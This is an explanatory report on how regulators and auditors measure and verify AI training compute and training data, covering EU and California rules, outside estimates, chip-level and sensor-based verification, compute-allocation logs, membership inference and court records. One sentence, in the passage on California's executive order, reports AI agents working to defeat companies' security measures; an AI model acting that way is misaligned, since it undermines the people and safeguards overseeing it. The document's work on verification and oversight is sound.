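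Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, makes two specialised versions with another 10²⁴ each, and merges them by averaging their parameters. Counting the base once gives 10²⁵ FLOP, while counting it for each version gives 1.8 × 10²⁵. Mixture-of-experts models built from existing models are harder to count. If ten models took 10²⁵ FLOP each, Erben and colleagues would record only the largest figure, 10²⁵, because they think combining models mostly reuses existing abilities. They concede that developers could exploit this rule. The Commission asks developers to include the training behind any existing weights they build in, which suggests a total of at least 10²⁶.

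*Thomson* shows how these rules work in practice. Its developers followed the Commission's hardware method stage by stage and counted 32 chips that ran a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, including that scoring, made up 44% of the total compute for the larger model. The Commission has separate rules for companies that modify another company's model, so the published total covers only the modification and excludes the training of the Qwen model they started from.

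### When a developer knows its total

A developer's estimate of the compute in a training run becomes more precise as the run approaches. Erben and colleagues describe a typical sequence, based partly on informal discussions with employees because companies publish little about their planning. Three to twelve months before training, a developer knows how much compute it could have and roughly how large the model might be. One to three months before, it settles the architecture and the amount of data. Then, usually two to six weeks before, it runs small-scale experiments and replaces some of its assumptions with measurements.

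The developer can estimate the run's compute with high confidence once it has fixed the configuration and committed the chips. Erben and colleagues recommend notifying the regulator at this point, before the developer spends most of the compute. Their timeline puts this point a few days to two weeks before training, but elsewhere they suggest three to four weeks. The notice can give a regulator time to prepare, but it provides little evidence about risk because there is no model to test yet.

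The Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. The estimate may be out by up to 30%. In the worked example, a developer who knew only that utilisation would be between 30 and 50% could report 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and be at most 25% out. The 30% margin matters more near the threshold, where two acceptable estimates of the same run could fall on opposite sides.

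If the first estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep counting compute, because the Commission treats later work on the model as part of the same model's lifecycle. A base model that took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would reach 10²⁵ if post-training made up 20% of the final total, about the share that Erben and colleagues report for DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. If developers move to continuous training, there may be no single run whose start determines when to make the estimate.

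### Estimates from outside

Most developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how Epoch does this for its database of models. Epoch uses the developer's total if there is one, and otherwise prefers to count operations from the architecture and the data. If it has to estimate from chips and training time, it often assumes a utilisation of 30 to 50%.

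When a developer publishes almost nothing, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. It plots the scores of models with known compute, fits a curve for each test, and reads off how much compute would normally produce the new model's results. This method overestimates the compute of an unusually efficient model. Because the estimates assume that compute predicts capability, they can't be used to test whether it does, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such analyses.

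Epoch grades its confidence in each compute estimate, and each grade has a 90% interval. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the model's chips and training time. For the whole interval to lie above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, a confident estimate has to exceed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a speculative one has to exceed 3.1 × 10²⁶. An outside estimate can therefore show that a model is far above the threshold, but it can rarely show whether a model near the threshold exceeds it.

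Epoch based these intervals on judgement rather than on measured past errors. The best test would compare estimates with totals that developers later disclosed, but developers rarely disclose them, particularly for the models with the least certain estimates. The EngGPT2 and Thomson runs allow a partial test because their developers published both chip-hours and utilisation. Replacing the published utilisation with an assumed 30 to 50% shows how far off an outsider's estimate could be.

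| Model | Developer's total, in FLOP | Total at 30% utilisation | Total at 50% utilisation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | 5.7 × 10²² | 8.4 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1.5 to 2.5 times too high |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 to 2.2 times too low |

The errors go in opposite directions, and both are within Epoch's factor of 3. But this is an easy test because the outsider in the example knows the chip type and the exact number of chip-hours, which developers of leading models often keep secret. Both runs were also far smaller than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developers' own totals are estimates too.

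Outside figures can differ from legal totals even when neither contains a mistake. Epoch AI counts compute for pre-training and post-training but not for generating synthetic data, which the Commission includes when the data is private. Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset with an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP. But the dataset contains only notable models that developers have announced publicly, so it would not include a larger model that a company kept for internal use.

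## Auditing what a developer does with its compute

Anyone auditing a developer's use of compute has to check whether each declared training run was as described and whether the developer declared all of its runs. These checks are separate because a developer could describe one run accurately and omit another, and measuring the declared run more precisely would not reveal the omitted one.

### Checks that use existing records

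For declared runs, Erben and colleagues propose two checks that need no new hardware. In one, the regulator compares the developer's hardware-based and parameter-based compute totals with each other and with its own estimate from the energy the run consumed. The AI Act already lets the European Commission request the necessary information. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold discrepancy as evidence of non-compliance. This test is loose, since by their estimate honest figures differ by at most a factor of two, and it would miss most errors that matter near a threshold. It also can't detect fraud, because the figures come from the developer.

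The other check uses cloud providers' billing and usage records. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks would suggest a large training run, and their combined capacity over that time sets an upper limit on its size. These records are more independent than the developer's own, unless the provider and the developer are the same company, as at Google. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which creates a legal obstacle, so Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud providers for data as proof of compliance.

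A regulator looking for undeclared runs would start with the organisations capable of carrying one out. Cloud providers could verify the identity of customers who rent more than a certain amount of compute, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also keep a register of large clusters and supplement it with the satellite and energy evidence used to look for undeclared sites. A US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters with a peak capacity above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A cluster would need about 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers to reach that capacity, but about 3,200 could reach the EU threshold in 90 days. A register with that cut-off would list the largest developers but miss many clusters that could train a model the EU regulates more strictly.

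Employees may know about either kind of problem, and the AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to them. But none of these methods lets a regulator confirm directly what happened during a run. In April 2026 Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

### Re-running a sample of the work

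Repeating a training run would check it, but would take as much compute as the original and require the developer to hand over its model, data and code. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a method that takes less compute and could also keep the model confidential. Later proposals use many of the same elements.

During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model's parameters at regular intervals, along with the data and settings it used between them. It gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of each snapshot, a short code calculated from the file. The auditor can't reconstruct the model from the fingerprint but can later use it to check whether the developer has changed the file, which commits the developer to one account of the run.

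The auditor also needs a record that the developer doesn't control. In Shavit's design, the chips occasionally log fingerprints of the parameters in their memory, and inspectors collect the logs from a sample of chips. A fingerprint that matches no declared run would suggest the chip had done undeclared work. In other designs, devices attached to the network record the data passing between chips, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the chips.

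Finally, the auditor chooses a few intervals at random. A small cluster that both sides have inspected loads the snapshot from the start of each interval, repeats the training with the declared data and compares the result with the next snapshot. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. The cluster then releases only the outcome of the test.

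Sampling saves a lot of compute, but it is better at finding widespread errors than brief ones. Suppose the auditor re-runs 30 of 1,000 equal intervals, which takes about 3% of the original compute. If the records are false for 100 intervals, the chance of finding at least one is about 96%. If they are false for only 10, the chance falls to about 26%. A successful re-run shows only that the recorded data would have produced the next snapshot. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers still need to develop reliable tests of whether the data and code are genuine.

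Re-running declared work also doesn't show that the chips did nothing else. To check that, the auditor has to add up the declared work and compare it with what the cluster could have done in the same period, which requires a good estimate of utilisation. In the earlier worked example, an auditor who couldn't tell whether 30% or 40% utilisation was realistic would be unable to account for 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than half the EU threshold.

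### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues extend this approach to agreements between rival states. For declared work, inspectors would verify that the developer produced its models as claimed and that the results of any required tests are genuine. For undeclared work, they would verify that all activity at known data centres is accounted for and that no hidden data centres exist. The six layers are different ways of gathering this evidence.

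| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Most detailed view of how the chips are used | States may not trust the chip's supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Inspectors could add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
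| Analog sensors | A trusted cluster re-runs declared work, and instruments such as power meters show whether it accounts for all activity | Inspectors could add them to existing chips | Someone has to build the sensors and the trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are |
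| Staff interviews | Interviewers look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Depends on whether people can lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect information from human, cyber and signals sources | A state may be able to act alone | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Each layer, if fully implemented, should be able to verify compliance by itself. Having several helps because they would fail for different reasons. For example, a flaw in a chip's security would not stop an engineer from reporting a secret project. But Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to circumvent the technical layers until there is substantial progress on the problems they list. The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance much sooner, though no one knows how strong it would be.

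For the technical layers, the two sides have to trust the verification equipment as well as the results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that combines network taps with repeated computation. The inspector receives a disclosure in a format agreed beforehand and learns nothing else. Neither side has to trust any single digital component, because the system repeats calculations and cross-checks them. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could eventually replace the repetition, but they are not yet practical for this purpose.

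### What exists and what is still a proposal

Ansari rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms by readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as working prototypes or production systems. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The table gives the ratings for five ways of monitoring how developers use compute.

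| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Currently deployable | They cover one provider at a time and omit chips that developers run themselves |
| Software that recognises AI training from chip and network activity | Currently deployable with cooperative users, near-term otherwise | No one has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion |
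| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Near-term | Providers would have to coordinate with one another |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | Other heavy computing can look similar |
| Operation counters built into chips | Requires R&D | No working prototype is secure enough for an audit |

In 2025, before these ratings appeared, the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* listed the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future. This is reasonable for the amount, since providers already have the records, but optimistic for allocation if the developer doesn't cooperate. Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only in cooperative conditions.

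A secure counter on each chip would be the most direct way to measure compute use. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but the counters are for debugging, and the chip's firmware can access them. More secure designs would add either many small security blocks, which would take up less than 1% of an H100, or a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything the chip sends and receives. The main obstacle is time. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips had the feature. If work had started in April 2026, these counters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

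More broadly, Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most useful for treaties, including secure counters and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, are also the least mature. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, reports that little had changed by 1 December 2026. It concludes that a treaty to pause training would for now probably mean shutting down data centres, and that better verification tools would allow them to reopen.

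Sensors outside the chip may be ready sooner. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current a chip drew over 23.4 hours with a Rogowski coil, a sensor that fits around a cable. Kimpson trained a detection program only on permitted work (sitting idle or answering queries) and had it flag anything that looked different. It detected all 188 episodes in which model training alternated with permitted work, after a median delay of three seconds.

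The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip in a cluster of 10,000 produced false alarms that often, inspectors would receive about 1,100 an hour. They would need a way to combine signals from many chips before acting on them. The method also depends on a trustworthy recording of permitted work. If the operator ran training during that recording, the program could miss training later. The experiment tested only whether a chip was training, so it doesn't show that the sensor could measure the size of a declared training run.

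### A log of every chip-hour

A company that agrees to an audit can provide far more detail than sensors, because its own systems already record much of what its chips do. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and pay an outside auditor to verify the figures. They want the disclosures to support "pacing", which means slowing AI development by moving compute from research that makes models more capable to other uses, such as serving customers.

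The company would start by logging every job on its chips. Each entry would give the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs would also include the code and data, and links to any jobs they started. Entries for model answers to queries would show whether the company later used the answers for training. Unlike the legal count of training compute, the log would cover failed experiments as well as final runs.

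Next, the company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimate how much capacity had been idle. People and AI systems would then classify each job according to whether it contributed to capabilities. In an invented example from Dean and Larsen, capabilities research takes 64% of the compute, serving customers 19%, other research 4%, and systems that check for misuse another 4%. Another 2% produces answers for customers that the company then uses in training, and 7% is idle.

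The company would publish these shares, say, every two weeks, along with its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. Companies under pressure may misreport, so Dean and Larsen want the company to publish the figures in documents where a false statement has legal consequences, such as financial disclosures.

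Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, explains why the log has to cover more than large training runs. If a rule delayed those runs but did not restrict other research, companies could keep improving their algorithms and then advance suddenly once the delay ended. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland divides the auditor's task, as Baker and colleagues do, into verifying the claimed use of visible compute and making sure that no compute is hidden, and even a perfect log would accomplish only the first.

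Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version could withstand the pressure of an enforced slowdown. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to mislead the auditor. This estimate comes from an analysis of possible failures rather than from trial audits, and in a blog version of the proposal (2026) they say they are not very confident in any one detail. They also discuss a 15% limit on capabilities compute. If the 6% error is a share of all compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, or two-fifths more than the limit.

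### What counts as capabilities work

Classifying jobs by purpose is the weakest step. An auditor can measure the chip-hours a job uses, but can't infer its purpose from them. Suppose a team trains a model to follow instructions more reliably. This makes the model less likely to cause harm by misunderstanding a request, and also makes it a better product. Dean and Larsen would count this as capabilities work, since their definition includes anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. But much safety research improves capabilities to some degree, and reviewers could disagree about how much improvement is enough to count.

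Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set out three requirements for a definition. Limiting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, companies should not be able to avoid the limit by relabelling their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a job. They point out that counting all of a company's work as capabilities would meet all three, but they prefer a narrower definition because it would leave companies compute for safety research and let outsiders keep using the models.

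In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. This makes the definition harder to exploit, but safety projects misclassified this way would have to compete with capabilities research for the same limited compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns against this kind of side effect and says a good counting rule should aim not to discourage responsible risk management.

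Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That is sensible for deciding what to audit first, but the training of Tülu 405B showed that a step that uses very little compute can noticeably improve a model. An auditor who checked jobs in proportion to their chip-hours would almost never examine a step that small.

The definition would matter much more once a limit was in force, when regulators would rely on it most and a company would have the most to gain from a favourable classification. In Dean and Larsen's example without a limit, 66% of compute goes to capabilities and 4% to other research, so counting half of the other research as capabilities would raise the capabilities share to 68%. In their example of a company that is pacing, the shares are 20% and 11%, and the same change would raise the capabilities share to 25.5%, an increase of more than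 a quarter.

Two teams could test the definition by independently classifying the same sample of jobs. If their totals differed by several percentage points, the share of compute spent on capabilities would fail the test of measurability, even if the log was accurate. Regulators could still use the total chip-hours and the share used to serve customers, because measuring these requires less judgement.

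### Evaluators inside the company

Someone who works inside a company can check whether a compute job is labelled accurately by reading the code or asking the engineer who wrote it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

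OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal to a regulator that needed the findings before a model's release.

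Embedded evaluators could observe inputs that leave no trace outside the company. The most important is algorithmic insight. An unpublished method that halves the compute needed for a model would not show up in satellite images or electricity bills. Evaluators could also see which data went into a model, how a cluster's time was divided between experiments and final runs, and how much research the company had handed over to AI systems. Outsiders know how much compute went into Olmo 3's experiments only because the developers published their records. If a company keeps such records secret, an embedded evaluator may be the only independent person who can find out how much compute its experiments used.

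How much embedded evaluators see depends on the company. An evaluator whose scope covers a model's behaviour, for example, might never have reason to open the compute records. Embedded staff would also struggle to find a cluster that doesn't appear in any of the systems they can use, so auditors would still need chip sales records and other outside evidence to check that the company's list of clusters was complete. These arrangements are also voluntary, so a regulator can't count on having an evaluator at every developer.

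### California's auditor laws

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 provides for the state to designate independent verification organisations, which can review AI models and systems for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, and from 1 January 2029 auditors must register before carrying out a "covered AI audit". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both laws define such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

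Neither of California's new AI laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, requires developers to undergo audits, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. The title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could give the impression that they do. SB 813 is voluntary, and the state has until 1 May 2027 to set the criteria for designating auditing organisations. A developer's main incentive to use one is that the audit would be relevant, though not conclusive, if someone later sued the developer over harm from its AI. AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence and reporting.

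The laws could still make compute audits more credible. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including their disclosures in the safety frameworks they must publish under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. It is less clear whether an audit of those disclosures would count as a covered audit, because the definition depends on what state law requires, and neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 itself requires a compute log. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that separate Californian standards would add to regulatory fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing.

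SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and on public bodies to verify what they say. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, judge that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system for this to work. Newsom then issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September, citing apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI products and cases of AI agents working to defeat companies' security measures. According to Moses, the order directed state agencies to speed up the two auditor laws and to recommend, by 16 November 2026, whether independent verification should be mandatory and what role embedded auditors should have.

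## Training data: what can be declared and what can be traced

Embedded evaluators may be able to open a developer's training files. Everyone else has to rely on what the developer publishes, tests of the finished model, and what is disclosed in court. These sources show roughly how much data went into a model, but reveal much less about what the data was or where it came from.

### Counting tokens and judging text

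The amount of text in a training set has a natural unit, the token, and the developer's software counts tokens as it prepares the files. Two people would reach nearly the same figure if they first agreed on which tokeniser to use and how to treat repetition. A tokeniser is the program that splits text into tokens, and different tokenisers split the same page into different numbers of tokens. Repetition matters because if a developer trains a model on the same trillion tokens four times, the training set contains one trillion tokens, but the developer has to enter four trillion in the parameter method for calculating compute.

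Data quality has no agreed unit, though it can matter more than quantity. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built *DataComp-LM*, a competition in which teams keep the training recipe fixed and change only the data. They used a program to pick out the better web pages, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model. It scored 6.6 percentage points higher on a broad knowledge test than the previous best model trained on open data, and took 40% less compute to train. Other differences between the two models may explain part of the gain. Developers usually judge quality by training models on different mixes of data and comparing their scores, so their judgments depend on the tests they choose.

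Bengio and colleagues name data among the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030. To predict a shortage, forecasters would need to know how much good text developers had not yet used, and training data totals for past models don't show that.

### What developers have to publish

Developers disclose little about their data voluntarily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 20 of them about data. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The index's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025) reports that companies tended to score poorly on disclosing how they acquired data and what its properties were, such as size and languages. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model.

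Some of the fall reflects stricter indicators, but companies also cooperated less. The share that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%. IBM scored 95, so a company can meet nearly all the indicators if it wants to.

The EU now requires some disclosure. Since 2 August 2025, any developer that places a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training content. Developers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form they must fill in:

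- For each type of data, the developer selects one of three size bands. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion.
- It names every public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type.
- It lists the web domains in the top 10% by amount of content crawled. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- For commercially licensed data, it states only whether it has such licences and for which types of data.
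- For synthetic data, it names any general-purpose models on the market that produced the data and describes any others.

The size bands are too wide to be of much use. Olmo 3, with a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens, falls in the same band as a model trained on 2 billion. The Commission left out the exact mix of sources to protect trade secrets. Its AI Office, which enforces these rules, can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the developer used a particular work. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

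California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, which may be given as a range, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal information. Developers must also state whether they used synthetic data, but not which model produced it. Unlike the EU, California doesn't require a list of domains. In December 2025 xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that it would force the company to give away trade secrets.

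### A real summary and what an auditor would need

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a typical example from a leading developer. The table compares it with the records an auditor would need to check it.

| Subject | What OpenAI published | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | A count for each source, and how often the model read it |
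| Public datasets | Text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and a general description of others | The version of each dataset and the part left after filtering |
| Crawled websites | Categories, such as patent repositories and government resources | Crawler logs and the amount taken from each domain |
| Private data | Data from partners in a "diverse set of domains" | The contracts and the files delivered under them |
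| User data | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | The amount used and evidence that the opt-outs worked |
| Synthetic data | Output from GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed other models | The name of every model, with its prompts and outputs |

A careful reader can find questions to ask even without these records. OpenAI says it used public datasets of images, video and audio as well as text, but the only dataset it names is Common Crawl, for text. If no public image dataset exceeded the 3% cut-off, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them. That is possible, but an auditor would want to see the list. OpenAI also dates its crawling from about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded, and names only its own crawler. It may have obtained the older material from someone else, but it does not explain the date.

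Other developers also describe websites by category, as OpenAI does. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no developer had named the specific sites it crawled. The Commission's wording may have contributed, because it calls for a list of domains in one place and a "summarised narrative form" in another.

The threat of enforcement seems to have made developers publish summaries of their training content. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability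 Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but didn't have it.

The tracker grades summaries for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. GPT-6 Astra received C+ and D+, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 received C and D+. The best grades went mostly to smaller, more open projects, such as Switzerland's Apertus, which received A and A+. The assessors don't see the training files, so a good grade means that a developer has filled in the form well but doesn't confirm that the answers are true.

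The AI Office can go further by demanding information from developers. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that the Commission's questions covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity.

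### Testing a model for one text

A publisher who doubts a developer's summary can try to test the model with membership inference, which estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and training on a text usually raises the probabilities it gives to the tokens in that text. The tester runs the suspected text through the model and averages the probabilities of its tokens, then does the same with similar texts that the model can't have trained on, such as articles published after its training ended. A much higher average for the suspected text suggests that the model trained on it.

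Researchers often measure how accurately a test identifies a model's training texts by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random text the model wasn't trained on. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tried five methods on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training data is public, so they knew which texts it included. Most of the scores were below 0.6.

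A stronger way to test whether a model was trained on a given text is to train many comparison models, some with the text and some without it. Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, and the AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions. An outsider also couldn't afford to train comparison models at frontier scale.

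The results are poor mainly because a large model is trained on most texts only once or a few times among trillions of tokens, so each text has little effect on it. It is also hard to separate text that was in the training data from text that wasn't, because a new article may quote several old ones, and a page the developer never collected may have been copied to a site the developer did collect.

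Some membership tests look more accurate than they are because the fresh texts differ from the suspected ones in other ways, such as mentioning more recent events. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that simple programs could separate the two groups in several standard test sets without using the model, and that these programs did better than the published membership tests.

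Word-for-word reproduction of a long passage is much stronger evidence that the text was in the model's training data. But this happens mostly with texts that appear many times in the data, so if a model can't reproduce a text, that doesn't show that the developer left it out.

### Testing a collection, and proving what was in it

A newspaper with thousands of articles can combine many weak results using a method called dataset inference. Suppose training on a text raises the model's confidence by a tenth of its standard deviation across texts. For a single article, the AUC would be about 0.53. But the gap between the averages for 1,000 suspected articles and 1,000 fresh ones would be about 2.2 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in 80 tests.

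Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) used this principle in *LLM Dataset Inference*, combining several membership tests to identify which parts of a public dataset the Pythia models had trained on, with no false positives. The method needs texts that the model has not seen but that are otherwise like the suspected ones, and these are hard to find. Unpublished drafts by the same writers would work, but few people have enough of them.

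The only help these tests need from the developer is access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services restrict. If the developer cooperates further, a verifier can get much better evidence. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose a "proof of training data". As in Shavit's scheme for re-running parts of a training run, the developer first commits to its data and to snapshots of the model. The verifier then checks how well a snapshot predicts the data used immediately before it was taken. Models briefly memorize recent training data, so the snapshot should assign that data unusually high probability. If it doesn't, the developer may have declared the wrong data.

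This check takes far less compute than repeating the training, and in experiments it caught a wide range of false records. A small amount of undeclared data could still go undetected. The verifier also has to see the training data, unless zero-knowledge proofs become practical for large models. Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer trained on certain files, not how it obtained them.

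### What came out in court

The origin of a file can decide whether using it was legal. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books. In his June 2025 ruling, Judge William Alsup drew on the company's internal records to describe how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, mostly from two online libraries. Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Alsup held that scanning the bought books and training on books were fair use under US copyright law, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion.

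Banner Witcoff's *Biggest Public Copyright Settlement in History* notes that at least two judges in the same district have ruled that training on legally acquired material may be fair use. If a pirated copy and a scanned one contain exactly the same words, no test of the finished model could show which one the developer used; only the developer's records would.

Anthropic's public statements reveal little of this history. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* includes the company's description of a web crawler that follows website owners' instructions and avoids password-protected pages. That description may be accurate, but it doesn't cover books that Anthropic obtained in other ways. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) has one sentence on printed sources, which states that part of the data comes from "acquired physical texts" but gives no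 number or titles.

Litigation is still an unreliable way to observe data. The public learned the details of the 2021 and 2022 downloads several years later, and only because the authors' claim was strong enough to get them access to the company's files. The records also show what Anthropic acquired, which can differ from what it used to train each model. Alsup found that the company had kept pirated copies even after deciding not to train on them.

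A claimant with less evidence may never get that far. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case over the Gemini chatbot, the EU's Court of Justice received questions about both training and the chatbot's answers. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the court that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, but accepted that the chatbot had presumably used them to answer queries. Users can see an answer that draws on a particular article, but training leaves no such visible result. The EU's template covers only training, so developers don't have to disclose the material a chatbot looks up when it answers.

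Copyright settlements may encourage developers to keep better records of their training data. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) predicts that later plaintiffs will demand that developers identify, separate and destroy infringing data, perhaps including datasets derived from it. A developer can do this only if it knows which files came from which source.

### Distillation and the supplier's records

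When a developer trains a model on answers from a competitor's commercial model, the competitor has its own record of the exchanges, because its servers receive every question and can log the account, time and content. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek.

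These 16 million exchanges would barely affect a token count. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, they would come to 32 billion tokens, about half a percent of Olmo 3's training mix. But a developer can choose its questions to draw out the skills its own model lacks, so the exchanges could improve that model far more than the same amount of web text.

The supplier's records show that it sent the answers, but not that anyone trained a model on them. Anthropic used evidence such as internet addresses to link the accounts to the companies it accused. Outsiders can't check that evidence, and Anthropic competes with those companies. If a model's weights are free to download, a developer can distil the model on its own chips, and the supplier will have no record of it.

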